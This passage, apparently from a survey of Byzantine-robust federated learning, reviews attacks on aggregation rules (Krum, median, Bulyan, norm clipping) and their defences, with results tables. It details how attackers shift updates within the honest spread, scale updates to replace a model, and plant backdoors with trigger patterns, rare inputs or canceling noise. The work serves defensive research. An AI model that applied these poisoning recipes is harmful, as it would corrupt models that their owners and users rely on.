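Krum also counts the attackers' closeness to one another, so they can go somewhat above z = 1 and still be picked. With 12 attackers among 51 workers, and honest updates that differ only by independent noise, Krum picks an attacker for any z below about 1.36. A lone attacker has no copies of its update nearby, so it needs z below 1. Baruch and colleagues remarked that a single false update is enough to make Krum fail, but this is true only when z is below 1.

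### What the shift did to two image classifiers

Baruch and colleagues ran their tests on the two network designs that El Mhamdi and colleagues had used to test Bulyan. The smaller network classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and the larger sorted small photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes. Baruch and colleagues split the data among 51 workers, of which up to 12 were Byzantine, the most that Bulyan can tolerate.

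They first measured how much damage a shift does when no honest worker dilutes it. All 51 workers added zσ to every parameter, and the server averaged the results without any defence. The best accuracy the models reached, in per cent, was:

| Shift added by every worker | 0 | 0.5σ | 1σ | 1.5σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 96.1 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 77.8 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 59.6 | 28.4 | 20.9 | 17.5 |

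Guessing would score about 10 per cent on either task. Accuracy fell more on the photographs, which Baruch and colleagues attribute to greater disagreement among workers on a harder task. More disagreement means a larger σ, so the same z produces a larger shift.

They then attacked the defences. On the digits, 12 workers shifted their updates by 1.5σ, and accuracy fell under every defence, most of all under Krum. On the photographs, a fifth of the workers shifted their updates by 1σ. Accuracy fell by 28 per cent with plain averaging, 45 per cent with the trimmed mean, 52 per cent with Bulyan and 66 per cent with Krum, all relative to a baseline of 59.6 per cent.

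The distance each rule's output moves explains the order. The third column below assumes normally distributed honest values and 10 attackers among 51 workers. The trimmed mean here is the version they tested, which averages the n − 2f values nearest the median.

| Rule | Accuracy on photographs, per cent | Calculated shift of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 43 | 0.2σ |
| Trimmed mean | 33 | 0.5σ |
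| Bulyan | 29 | 0.8σ |
| Krum | 20 | 1σ |

Krum's 20 per cent accuracy is almost the same as the 20.9 per cent that the network reached when all 51 workers shifted by 1σ. Krum must therefore have picked an attacker in nearly every round, leaving the 41 honest workers with almost no influence on training. Even with 5 per cent of the workers Byzantine, Krum lost a third of its accuracy.

The tests used z values of 1 and 1.5, which are larger than the recipe allows. With 12 attackers among 51 workers, the attackers need 14 honest workers beyond their value, which limits z to 0.36 under the honest-only formula and 0.60 under the preprint's. Baruch and colleagues defend the larger values for Bulyan, where the attackers can make up almost half of the 27 updates that pass the first stage, but even there the honest-only formula gives 1.11. In the digit test at z = 1.5, Krum should reject the attackers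 according to the noise calculation, yet Baruch and colleagues report that Krum selected them. They tested the attack on Krum but did not prove that it works, and real updates evidently don't behave like independent noise.

The attack did real damage, but some of that damage came from updates that were out of range by its own standard. One NeurIPS reviewer called the experiments oversimplified, with small datasets and a single arrangement of workers. The reviewer also pointed to DRACO, a defence that Baruch and colleagues had not tested. DRACO has several workers repeat the same computation and works without assumptions about what attackers send.

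### Why plain averaging did best

Averaging did best in both tests. On the digits, 24 per cent of the workers shifted their updates by 1.5σ, which moved the average by 1.5 × 0.24 = 0.36σ and hardly changed accuracy. The robust rules do worse because they remove honest values on the side away from the attackers and keep the attackers' own, which raises the attackers' share of what is left. In the published abstract, Baruch and colleagues describe this as using the defences' power against them.

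The server still can't go back to plain averaging, because a single attacker can ruin the average by sending a large gradient. The attackers don't need to know which rule the server uses. Baruch and colleagues suggest having one attacker send a large gradient, in case the server simply averages, while the rest send shifted updates.

A size filter followed by an average looks like the obvious answer, since the filter would stop the one large update and the average would dilute the small ones. Baruch and colleagues did not try it. Xu and colleagues did, and their result is discouraging. They had 10 attackers among 50 workers and set z to 0.3, close to the 0.25 that the honest-only formula allows, and they assumed that the attackers knew every honest update. Besides the digits and the photographs they used pictures of clothing and short news articles. The photographs went to a stronger network,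 which reached 93.2 per cent without an attack. The table gives the best accuracy in per cent:

| Rule | Digits | Clothing | Photographs | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, no attack | 99.2 | 89.5 | 93.2 | 89.4 |
| Average | 84.5 | 79.8 | 55.9 | 79.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.5 | 54.3 | 43.8 | 67.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 74.4 | 45.1 | 27.4 | 32.4 |
| MultiKrum | 90.0 | 72.2 | 42.6 | 73.0 |
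| Bulyan | 98.9 | 88.6 | 74.5 | 85.5 |

Averaging again beat the median on all four tasks, and it beat the trimmed mean and MultiKrum on three. But Bulyan beat averaging on all four. So the advantage of averaging shrinks when the attackers stay within the range that the formula prescribes.

The average moved by only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06σ in these tests, but that was enough to lower accuracy on the photographs by 37 points. Across the million parameters of the earlier example, such a shift has length 0.06, more than half the length of the gradient, and unlike random noise, it doesn't cancel out from one round to the next.

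On the photographs, adding a size filter barely helped. Accuracy was 56.7 per cent when the server discarded updates shorter than a tenth of the median norm or longer than three times the median norm, and averaged the rest. It was 46.0 per cent when the server instead clipped updates to the median norm. At z = 0.3, a false update is shorter than an honest one if honest updates are mostly noise, as in the example. Clipping then shrinks the longer honest updates and leaves the false ones unchanged.

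Xu and colleagues also describe a version of the hybrid attack called ByzMean. Half of the attackers send μ − 0.3σ, and the other half send whatever makes the average of all 50 updates equal to that vector. With ten attackers, the second group has to send about μ − 2.7σ. This raises the shift of the average from 0.06σ to 0.3σ, and accuracy on the photographs dropped to 17.2 per cent. In the million-parameter example, the longer updates would be about 2.7 times the normal length, so a filter would stop them if its limit were 1.5 times the median norm, but not if it were three times.

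### Backdoors a fifth of a standard deviation wide

To plant a backdoor, the attackers must choose a direction, since a uniform shift won't teach it to the model. In the version by Baruch and colleagues, the attackers start from the estimated mean μ and train the model on the backdoor examples. The training includes a penalty that grows as a parameter moves away from μ, measured in units of zσ for that parameter. The attackers then clip every parameter to the range μ ± zσ and all send the result.

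Baruch and colleagues used 12 attackers out of 51 and z = 0.2, so no parameter of a false update was more than a fifth of a standard deviation from the estimated mean. Under any outlier test, such updates would rank as the most ordinary in the group. In one experiment the backdoor was a single training image that the attackers wanted the model to mislabel, and the model gave it their label more than 95 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell by less than 1 per cent on other digits and by up to 9 per cent on photographs.

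The second experiment used a pattern. In each round the attackers took 1,000 random training images, turned a square of 5 × 5 pixels in the upper left corner to full brightness, and labelled them all as class 0. The table shows the share of marked test images that the finished model then put in class 0, with the accuracy on ordinary photographs in the last column:

| Rule | Marked digits, per cent | Marked photographs, per cent | Accuracy on ordinary photographs, per cent |
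|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 36.9 | 7.3 | 59.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 100 | 80.7 | 55.6 |
| Krum | 100 | 95.1 | 52.5 |
| Bulyan | 99.9 | 84.3 | 51.9 |

Without an attack the photograph model scored 59.6, so an operator who didn't know what to expect would hardly notice a score of 55.6. Averaging diluted the backdoor but didn't make the model safe. When Baruch and colleagues raised z to 1 on the digits and gave the backdoor more weight in training, the averaged model put every marked image in class 0 and still scored 95.6 per cent on ordinary ones.

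The attack arguably violates the defences' assumptions without disproving their theorems. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer asked whether the result was close to a tautology, since it shows mainstream defences failing outside the conditions they were designed for. The meta-review called the attack strong and asked for a clearer account of the setting, because some of the rules may still be robust in the original one. That caveat is fair for Krum, whose proof requires the gradient to be much longer than the noise. But the proofs are less reassuring for anyone training a real network, because the variance between workers was too high for them even on handwritten digits, one of the easiest tasks.

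### A short distance does not fix the direction

In a single round, the uniform shift may not point against the gradient. If μ is positive in half of the parameters and negative in the rest, adding the same zσ everywhere can move the model at right angles to μ, and the harm comes from repeating the shift over many rounds. The attack in *Fall of Empires* instead targets direction, by trying to make the inner product of the true gradient and the aggregate negative. Xie and colleagues call this inner product manipulation.

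If a rule's output is guaranteed only to lie within distance r of μ, the inner product of the two can be as low as ‖μ‖(‖μ‖ − r), which is positive only when r is smaller than ‖μ‖. Suppose r = 6. Early in training, μ might be (30, 40), with length 50, and no vector within 6 of it has a negative inner product with it. Later, μ may have shrunk to (3, 4), with length 5. The vector (−0.6, −0.8) is exactly 6 away from (3, 4), so it satisfies the guarantee, but its inner product with μ is −5.

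Xie and colleagues showed that attackers can make this inner product negative on average for both the coordinate-wise median and Krum. They did not dispute the earlier proofs.

For the median they took the worst case that the rule is meant to survive, n = 2f + 1, and proved that attackers can reverse it whenever every coordinate of μ satisfies

|μ_j| < σ/√f

The proof takes the case where μ_j is positive and all f attackers send values below the lowest honest one. There are f + 1 honest values, so the median of the whole set is the lowest honest value. A known bound on the extremes of a sample puts that value, on average, at least σ/√f below μ_j, so the median is negative on average whenever μ_j is smaller than σ/√f. With 25 workers, 12 of them attackers, this limit is 0.29σ. The limit is cautious. If the honest values are normally distributed, the lowest of the 13 lies on average about 1.67σ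 below their mean, so the median is negative on average for any μ_j up to about 1.67σ. Gradients shrink late in training, so μ_j eventually falls below the limit.

The paper's small example, with honest values −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and attackers at −4 and −2, just meets the condition, with σ/√f at 0.115 and the mean at 0.1. The attack would also work with values much closer to the honest ones. If both attackers send −0.11, the median is still −0.1, while the average of all five values is +0.016, which has the right sign, so the average again does better than the robust rule against an in-range attack.

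### Krum fails at small sizes, the median at any

Against Krum, all attackers send −ε times the honest mean, where ε is a small positive number. Xie and colleagues again took the largest number of attackers f that the rule allows, with n = 2f + 3 workers, so Krum counts f + 1 neighbours. Each attacker has f − 1 identical copies at distance zero, so only two honest neighbours add to its score. An honest worker's score is the sum of f + 1 distances that are all greater than zero. With enough workers, the honest scores must exceed the attackers', and Krum outputs the reversed vector. The proof assumes that each honest update lies no farther from the honest mean than the mean's length, so it covers cases with much less noise than the million-parameter example.

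"Enough" means

n − f > 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2

which requires 39 workers for ε = 1 and 1,767 for ε = 0.1. In practice Krum fails with far fewer. Xie and colleagues give an example with six honest values, 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers. The table shows what happens when the attackers send −0.1, as in their example, and when they send −100 instead:

| Rule | Attackers send −0.1 | Attackers send −100 |
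|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.11 | −33.2 |
| Median | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Krum | −0.1 | 0.14 |

The honest mean is 0.22. Krum rejects the enormous values and accepts the tiny ones, which is the opposite of what the average needs. Only the median has the right sign in both columns, but it would not if the attackers were one short of a majority.

Xie and colleagues tested the median and Krum on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, replacing 12 honest updates with false ones for the median and 11 for Krum. They chose which workers to replace at random each round, so no worker was permanently Byzantine and a record of past behaviour would not have identified the attackers. They ran each experiment ten times. Krum failed at small ε, including ε = 1, but withstood the attack at ε = 10.

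They summarise the result as large reversed gradients breaking the median and small ones breaking Krum, but in their own figures the median failed at ε = 0.1 as well as at ε = 10. It even stopped learning at ε = 0, when the attackers sent only zeros. The reason is the one that Baruch and colleagues exploited. If 12 of 25 workers send the same value, and at least one honest worker lies on each side of it, that value is the median. When noise dominates, this happens in almost every parameter, so sending zeros freezes the model and sending −0.1 times the mean drives it slowly backwards. A larger ε drives it backwards faster until the false value passes the lowest honest one, after which increasing ε has no further effect.

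Earlier experiments did not reveal these failures because of the attacks they used. Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum against a reversed gradient scaled up to be very long, which Krum rejects. Yin and colleagues changed the labels of training images, replacing each digit d with 9 − d. Xie and colleagues suspect that changing the labels this way puts false values on both sides of the honest ones, so the false values partly cancel each other out.

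Nor does ε have a fixed meaning as a size. With 25 workers and 11 attackers, and honest updates that differ only by independent noise, Krum selects the reversed vector when

(1 + ε)² < 11 · (length of the noise / length of μ)²

Krum fails for ε up to 2.3 when the noise is as long as the gradient, and for ε up to about 32 when the noise is ten times as long. The million-parameter example is the noisier case. There, a reversed gradient with ε = 10 has length 1.0, and an honest update has length 1.005. A size filter would pass that reversed gradient, and also one with any smaller ε that works against Krum.

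### Standard tests, often at mild settings

Both attacks have become routine tests for new defences. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) uses them on a system where workers send only a random selection of coordinates. The attackers select coordinates in the same way and alter only those. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) studies models that attach error ranges to their predictions, and finds that the shifted update still degrades Krum and MultiKrum in particular.

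The settings vary so much that readers can learn little about an attack's strength from its name. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) sets z to 0.1, which it calls mild, and ε to 0.1. With one attacker in five, a reversed update at ε = 0.1 only shortens the step of a plain average by 22 per cent, though it can still capture a rule like Krum that outputs a single update. The paper also tests a stronger attack that combines the two ideas from 2019. It measures the shift in multiples of σ, as Baruch and colleagues did, but pushes each coordinate against the sign of the honest mean. In the million-parameter example, 12 attackers out of 50 using this attack would reverse a plain average at any z above 0.42, with updates less than half as long as an honest one.

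## 2019–2022: What a size limit stops in federated learning, and what it lets through

In most of the tests described so far, a fifth or more of the workers were Byzantine, and every worker reported in every round. In federated learning on phones, the server picks a few dozen phones per round from thousands or millions, so an attacker who controls one phone in a hundred may be absent from most rounds. The server may also be unable to see individual updates, which rules out Krum and the median. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers tested how much a limit on update length helps under these conditions by running similar attacks with and without the limit.

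### Replacing the whole model in one round

An attacker whose phone may be selected only once needs an attack that works in a single round. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes one, called model replacement. The attacker trains its own copy of the model on a mix of ordinary and backdoor examples until the copy, w*, performs well on both. It then scales up its update so that the server's average equals w*.

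Suppose 30 phones with equal amounts of data report, and the server adds the average of their updates to the current model w_t. The attacker sends

30 · (w* − w_t)

Averaging divides this by 30, so the new model is

w_{t+1} = w* + (u_2 + … + u_30) / 30

where u_2 to u_30 are the honest updates. These are short when the model has almost finished training, so the result is close to w*. The attack therefore works best late in training. It also requires the attacker to know roughly how many phones report, how much data they hold and what learning rate the server uses.

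The scaling makes the update easy to spot. If w* is 0.5 away from w_t, the update has norm 15. In most rounds of the handwriting experiment by Sun and colleagues, 90 per cent of honest updates had norms below 2.

### A limit of 3 works and a limit of 5 does not

Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the limit M and adapts to it. With 30 phones in a round, the attacker trains its copy as before but repeatedly pulls it back to within M/30 of the current model. It then multiplies the change by 30, which gives an update no longer than M. The limit therefore keeps one attacker from moving the model more than M/30 in one round, or 0.1 when M = 3.

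The attacker wanted the model to classify 7s written by 30 chosen writers, about 300 images, as 1s. Honest phones could hold the same kind of images with correct labels. One attacker took part in every round, which corresponds to 3.3 per cent of all phones. A size limit of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, but limits of 5 and 10 did not stop it. At a limit of 5, adding a little random noise to every parameter weakened the backdoor further, again with only a small loss of accuracy.

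The share of attackers mattered as much as the size limit. Even without any defence, the backdoor became much less reliable when fewer than 1 per cent of the phones were malicious.

These are good results for a defence that takes so little computation, but they depend on a tight limit. The limit that worked was about 1.5 times the length that 90% of honest updates stayed under, and 2.5 times that length was too loose. The task also made defence easier, because every phone's owner writes 7s and honest updates therefore kept training the model to recognise them correctly. Sun and colleagues suggested that an attacker who planned over several rounds might do better.

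### Backdoors on inputs that few people have

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) replied in *Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning*. Their attacks used edge cases, meaning ordinary inputs that are rare in the training data. For the photograph classifier, the attackers labelled pictures of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. For the digit classifier, they labelled 7s from Swedish church records of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries as 1s. A text classifier learned to treat praise for the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

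They tried three kinds of attacker:

1. One that only changes its training data and otherwise follows the rules.
2. One that also pulls its model back during training, so that its update never exceeds the limit.
3. One that does this and then scales the update up to the limit, as in model replacement.

An attacker took part in one round in ten. On the photographs and the text, the second and third kinds of attack got past all five defences once Wang and colleagues had carefully tuned the length of the updates. The defences were norm clipping, Krum, MultiKrum, a version of the geometric median, and clipping with a little noise. The first kind of attack produced long updates, which Krum rejected, but it still succeeded against clipping, probably by planting a little of the backdoor at a time.

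The backdoor was weak when the attacker trained on too few edge cases or only on edge cases. The attack also weakened when honest phones held some of the same rare images with correct labels, but it was still fairly strong when they held half of those images.

Wang and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason why a short update can be enough. Image classifiers are known to be vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool the model. They proved that if changes of size ε to the inputs can fool a network, then a change to the weights of one layer can plant a backdoor on the unaltered inputs. The size of that change is at most

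ε · √k / ρ

where k is the number of backdoor inputs and ρ measures how distinctly the layer represents the different examples. The model's answers on all other training examples stay the same. So if tiny changes to the input are enough, tiny changes to the weights can be too. The proof requires the layer to have at least as many units as there are examples, however, and the photograph dataset has 50,000 training images. It is better evidence that a short backdoor can exist than that attackers will find one in a real network.

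Stricter filters that reject unfamiliar updates also reject honest workers whose data is unfamiliar. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues gave correctly labeled Southwest pictures to ten honest workers. Krum never selected any of the ten, and MultiKrum selected one only when several of them took part in the same round.

### Why common inputs are protected and rare ones are not

Lycklama and colleagues set out to explain why the two studies seem to contradict each other. They attacked the same two models with both common targets (ordinary 7s and green cars) and rare ones (European-style 7s and Southwest planes). One attacker took part, either in a single round or in every round, among 30 workers for the digits and 40 for the photographs.

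Without a norm limit, a single false update, scaled by 30 for the digits and by 100 for the photographs, planted the backdoor on a common input. Limits of 4 for the digits and 5 for the photographs stopped this, even when the attacker used any of three methods designed to work within such a limit.

Without a size limit, an attacker who took part in every round kept the backdoor's success rate above 95 per cent on digits and 80 per cent on photographs. Limits of 1 and 5 prevented this with hardly any loss of ordinary accuracy. Limits of 10 and 30 were loose enough to let the attack succeed again, while limits of 0.1 and 1 slowed training because honest workers had to shrink their updates too much.

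The outcome on rare inputs depended on how often the attacker took part. The table summarises the results with a limit of 1.5 times the median norm, and for comparison the single-round attack with no limit:

| Attack | Common input | Rare input |
|---|---|---|
| One round, no limit | Succeeds, then almost disappears within a few rounds | Succeeds, and on the digits lasts at least 200 rounds |
| One round, with limit | Fails | Fails |
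| Every round, with limit | Stays below 10 per cent | Reaches 50 per cent after 75 rounds (digits) or 500 (photographs) |

Part of the explanation is that models have to memorise unusual cases to get them right. Collections of photographs or text contain many small groups of unusual examples, such as cars seen from odd angles, and a model can't infer the right answers for these groups from the common cases. Large neural networks have enough capacity to memorise even a false label for random noise, and in these experiments a model trained under the size limit did so almost perfectly in fewer than 100 rounds.

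The second part is what the honest workers do. If an attacker tries to teach the model that 7s are 1s, most of the other 29 workers hold 7s, and their updates counteract the attack in the same round. If the attacker tries to teach it that Southwest planes are trucks, hardly any workers have a picture that would correct the mistake. A size limit restricts how much one worker can change the model, but a small change is enough on a rare input because the other updates do little to oppose it.

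Lycklama and colleagues tested this by adding an artificial pattern of pixels to common images, which made them a new and very rare group. The backdoor that had failed now worked, and its success rose by more than 85 per cent on the digits and 25 per cent on the photographs. The bright square that Baruch and colleagues used as a trigger is a similar pattern, and it was also absent from honest workers' data.

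On rare inputs, a worker that trained normally on mislabelled data was at least half as successful as one that crafted its updates. Any filter strict enough to stop such a worker would also stop honest workers from teaching the model about rare cases. Lycklama and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in how models learn, and that size limits are still worthwhile because attacking in a single round is easy while taking part in every round is hard.

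That last step is disputable. Wang and colleagues varied how often the attacker took part and found that even at one round in a hundred, the attacker could still implant the backdoor if training ran long enough. But in three of their five tasks only ten workers reported per round, so a lone attacker supplied a tenth of the average in each round it joined.

### When honest updates shrink and the limit does not

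In *SparseFed*, Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) found that a size limit could also fail on common inputs. They simulated 35,000 devices on a handwriting task, with each device taking part once. Of these, 1,000 were attackers trying to make the model read 7s as 1s. With a limit of 5, the attack succeeded on every target. It also succeeded on every target in three other image tasks, where about 2% of devices were attackers and they all sent the same update.

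The likely reason is that the limit stayed at 5 while honest updates shrank. Devices multiply their updates by a learning rate before sending them, and engineers usually lower that rate to almost zero by the end of training. Panda and colleagues point out that an attacker's update may then be hundreds of times longer than an honest one, which makes model replacement possible again within the limit. A threshold tied to the median norm avoids this.

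Tightening a fixed limit has a cost. In a test with 100 attackers among 10,000 devices, using a simpler attack, Panda and colleagues obtained these figures on photographs:

| Limit | Ordinary accuracy, per cent | Attack success, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.7 | 100 |
| 5 | 83.0 | 13.6 |
| 1 | 69.1 | 1.4 |

They also note that clipping can work against a server that later looks for outliers, because a shortened false update may be harder to spot. They answer that an attacker who would benefit from this can shorten its own updates, so clipping gives it no new advantage. In their tests with attackers who did not collude, clipping cut the attack's success from 38.6 to 10 per cent against Bulyan, and from 100 to 71.6 per cent against the trimmed mean.

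Their own defence clips every update, averages them, and then applies only the k largest changes, carrying the rest over to later rounds. An attacker's changes must be large to be among those k, and clipping prevents them from being that large. Attack success fell to between 2 and 23 per cent on the four tasks. Without an attack, accuracy on photographs dropped from 90 to 80 per cent when k was 1,000 out of 6.6 million parameters, and to 87 per cent when k was 50,000.

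### When the server can see only the sum

An update can reveal a lot about the data on the phone that sent it, so many federated systems use secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. Suppose three phones have the values 2, 5 and 3 for some parameter. They agree on random masks that add up to zero, say 7, −4 and −3, and send 9, 1 and 0. The server adds these and gets 10, the correct sum, but can't work out any phone's value.

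This protects the attacker as well. If one phone sends a value of 1,000, the server gets a strange total but can't tell which phone caused it. Krum and the median can't run, because they need the individual updates. Cryptographers have general methods for computing such rules on encrypted data, but Lycklama and colleagues judged that these need far too many resources at the scale of a phone deployment.

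A limit on an update's length, or norm, is much simpler to check. The norm is below M when one number, the sum of the squared coordinates, is below M². Each phone first commits to its update, which hides the update and prevents the phone from changing it later. It then attaches a zero-knowledge range proof, a short proof that a hidden number lies in a certain range, which doesn't reveal the number to the server. Lycklama and colleagues built a system, also called RoFL, that enforces either this limit or a limit on each coordinate separately.

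The phones have to do the clipping themselves, because the server can't shrink an update it can't see. An honest phone clips its update and proves that it did. If a proof fails, the server discards the update and flags the phone. The server also has to check that the masks cancel, because ordinary secure aggregation keeps inputs private but doesn't guarantee a correct sum. A malicious phone could use inconsistent masks to corrupt the total even if its update were within the size limit.

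The server needs to know the norms of the updates to set the limit at a multiple of their median. Lycklama and colleagues let the phones report their norms openly, reasoning that a single number reveals little. They don't require proof of these reports, because a minority of false reports can't move the median far.

That convenience has kept norm limits in use. *FedGraM* (2025) proposes a different defence but still describes them as widely used in practice and easy to combine with cryptographic tools. SparseFed also needs only the sum of the clipped updates, so a norm limit is not the only possible check, but SparseFed still depends on one to clip the updates.

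### The case for a size limit at realistic shares

Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of them at Google, make the strongest case that a size limit is enough against untargeted attacks. They argue that most earlier papers assumed the attacker controls far too large a share of devices. A keyboard app such as Google's Gboard has about a billion installations, so controlling 25 per cent of them would mean controlling 250 million phones. They put a realistic share at up to 0.01 per cent for an attacker who breaks into phones and forges updates, and up to 0.1 per cent for one who only tampers with the data on the phones.

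Part of the argument is that controlling many phones is expensive. An attacker might buy phones at roughly $25 each and take control of their software. For an app with a billion users, matching 0.01 per cent of its users would take 100,000 phones, or $2.5 million, and 1 per cent would cost $250 million. The attacker would then have to avoid detection and keep up with frequent changes to the training code, and could instead use the same phones for bank fraud. An insider at the company might control a much larger share of phones, but could probably control the server too.

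They then attacked three tasks with between 1,000 and 34,000 simulated phones, of which the server picked 25 or 50 per round. Their in-range attack trains the model in reverse, taking steps that raise the loss on ordinary data. It then rescales the update so that its norm exactly equals the limit, which they assume the attacker knows. Against rules with no stated limit, it starts from the average norm of the honest updates the attacker can see. They also ran the attack by Baruch and colleagues and two later ones.

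With up to 1 per cent of the phones compromised, the best attack on norm clipping lowered accuracy by less than one point on all three tasks. MultiKrum and the trimmed mean did no better. Clipping also took far less computation. Krum-type rules compare every pair of updates, which means 12.5 million comparisons for the 5,000 phones that a large system may use in a round. With no attack, clipping matched the plain average at 86.6 per cent accuracy on photographs, while Bulyan reached 81.1 and Krum 46.9.

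The study also included a longer test, with 0.1 per cent of the phones compromised for 5,000 rounds. Clipping lost a little under five points, while MultiKrum and the trimmed mean lost nothing. This is the study's most worrying result for a service that trains continuously, because the loss came from a tenth as many attackers as in the tests where clipping lost less than one point.

### What random selection does and does not do

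Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute much of this robustness to the way the server picks phones. When few are compromised, most rounds contain no attacker and training proceeds normally. The million-parameter example shows how the share matters. There the honest signal μ has length 0.1 and updates have length 1.005. Suppose the server picks 50 phones at random per round and attackers send updates of that length directly against μ:

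| Compromised phones, per cent | Chance that a round includes one, per cent | Average movement along μ per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0999 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 39.5 | 0.089 |
| 10 | 99.5 | −0.011 |

With 1 per cent of clients malicious, training is a tenth slower. With 10 per cent, just past the tipping point of about 9 per cent worked out earlier, training moves the model in the wrong direction.

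Random selection doesn't change the average share of attackers in a round. Shejwalkar and colleagues confirmed that picking more or fewer phones made no noticeable difference under the robust rules. The number picked does matter for a plain average, because one selected attacker is enough to wreck the model.

Their results for a plain average are less reassuring than they look. They report that with 0.01 per cent of phones forging, accuracy on handwritten characters falls by only about 2 points, though their introduction puts the loss at 10. They note that once a forging phone is selected, a model trained with a plain average learns nothing more. At this share, an attacker appears about once in 200 rounds, so a run of 500 rounds has a 92 per cent chance of including at least one. But they score each run by the best accuracy the model reached at any time, so the score largely reflects the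 model before the attack.

Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, object on similar grounds. They argue that security concerns the worst case, and that an attacker the server happens to select near the end can ruin the model when no rounds are left to repair it. A size limit of M answers most of this objection, because one phone among 50 can then move the model by at most M/50.

### Fake phones, and what changes at ten per cent

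Cao and Gong's larger objection is that an attacker does not need to break into any phones. Free software can imitate several Android phones at once on an ordinary computer, and the attacker fully controls each one. These fake phones hold no real data, so the attacker knows only the models that the server sends out.

That turns out to be enough. The attacker picks a bad model w′, for instance one with random parameters, and in every round each fake phone sends

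λ · (w′ − w_t)

which points from the current model towards the bad one. The factor λ was a million in most of their experiments. Without a limit this is a large-gradient attack, and 1 per cent of fake phones reduced a plain average to guessing. With a limit, each update shrinks to length M and still points towards w′.

One test used pictures of clothing, 1,000 real phones and 100 fake ones. With a norm limit M followed by a trimmed mean, the model reached an accuracy of 0.85 without an attack. Its best accuracy under attack was 0.68, when M was about 100. A smaller M weakened the attack but also shortened the honest updates, which lowered accuracy even without an attack. With a norm limit and a plain average, accuracy stayed close to that of random guessing.

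Selecting only 1 per cent of the phones per round didn't help the trimmed mean, as the calculation above suggests. Two simpler attacks, one that sent random noise and one that reversed the model's last step, reduced the trimmed mean's accuracy on shopping records by at most 4 points, while the steady pull towards w′ reduced it by 32. Cao and Gong suspect that the simpler attacks push in different directions from round to round and partly cancel out. Later attacks by fake phones, such as PoisonedFL, also rely on a consistent direction.

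Shejwalkar and colleagues had assumed that a production system can recognise fake accounts, and they say that a company facing millions of them should fix that before it uses federated learning at all. Ten per cent of a billion-user app would be 100 million imitated phones, far more than a few computers can run. But ten per cent of a 1,000-user app is only 100, and Cao and Gong tested at that scale. The two groups disagree mostly about how well the company checks who joins, which neither tested.

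In tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues, even attackers who only mislabelled data could do real damage under a size limit when they made up 10 per cent of clients. More elaborate rules didn't protect the model either. On handwritten characters, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy than clipping did. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, lists an honest majority as the condition for norm clipping, but these results suggest that the damage starts long before attackers reach one half.

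An attacker can control 10 per cent of a small group without adding fake participants. If ten hospitals train a model together, for example, compromising one is enough. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this unlikely because hospitals and banks sign contracts and employ professionals to maintain their software. Their reasoning addresses how often a compromise will happen, but not how much damage it could do.

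Later work has not always used the small shares of malicious phones that Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend. In their first experiments in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a fifth of the phones in each round malicious. They studied systems in which honest phones clip the gradient of each training example and add random noise to protect users' privacy. Sun and colleagues had found that noise weakens backdoors. Li and colleagues found that it also hides them, because six existing defences could not tell a false update containing the usual noise from the others.

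The attackers can then avoid the weakening by choosing noise that cancels when their updates are added. In the simplest case, one sends b + r and another sends b − r, where b is the backdoor and r looks like ordinary privacy noise. Each update is mostly noise, but their sum is 2b. Li and colleagues' attack, which uses this idea, succeeded 90.3 per cent of the time on average across the six defences and four datasets.

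## 2020–2026: Small pushes that add up over many rounds

The attack that moved the average by only 0.06σ per round did so much harm to Xu and colleagues' photograph classifier because it pushed in nearly the same direction every round. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, tested this by running the attack from *A Little Is Enough* against a trimmed mean and reversing the sign of the shift every other round. The false updates were as large and as hard to spot as before, but the model now trained normally. Without the reversals, the shifts in consecutive rounds had an average cosine similarity of 0.94, because the attackers build them from the spread of the honest updates, which changes slowly.

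An attack whose small pushes add up over many rounds is called time-coupled. Rules such as the median and Krum use only the current round's updates, so they cannot detect a push repeated across rounds.

### A limit on every rule without memory

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that a rule cannot stop small pushes from adding up over many rounds if its result would stay the same when the workers' names were shuffled in every round. The average, the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan all fit this description because they ignore which worker sent each update. So does a size filter, even one that sets its threshold from earlier rounds, as long as it keeps no record of who sent what.

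For every such rule there is a training problem on which the loss stays above its minimum by at least the order of

δ · dσ² / h

Here dσ² is the total variance, the average squared length of the noise in an honest update. The loss is strongly convex, so it is shaped like a bowl, and the strong-convexity constant h measures its curvature where it is flattest. The number of rounds does not appear in the formula, so longer training doesn't reduce the error. A smaller h increases the error, because the same small push then moves the model farther from the minimum, to a higher loss.

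The proof sets up two situations that look identical to the server. Suppose there are 600 workers and the model has one parameter, x.

- In situation A, every worker is honest. A worker's gradient is hx for 59 batches out of 60 and hx − 7.75 for the other one. The rare batches carry real information. They make the average gradient hx − 0.129, so the best value of x is 0.129/h.
- In situation B, 540 honest workers always compute exactly hx, so the best value of x is 0. The other 60 workers are Byzantine. In each round about ten of them send hx − 7.75, and they vary the number as chance would in situation A.

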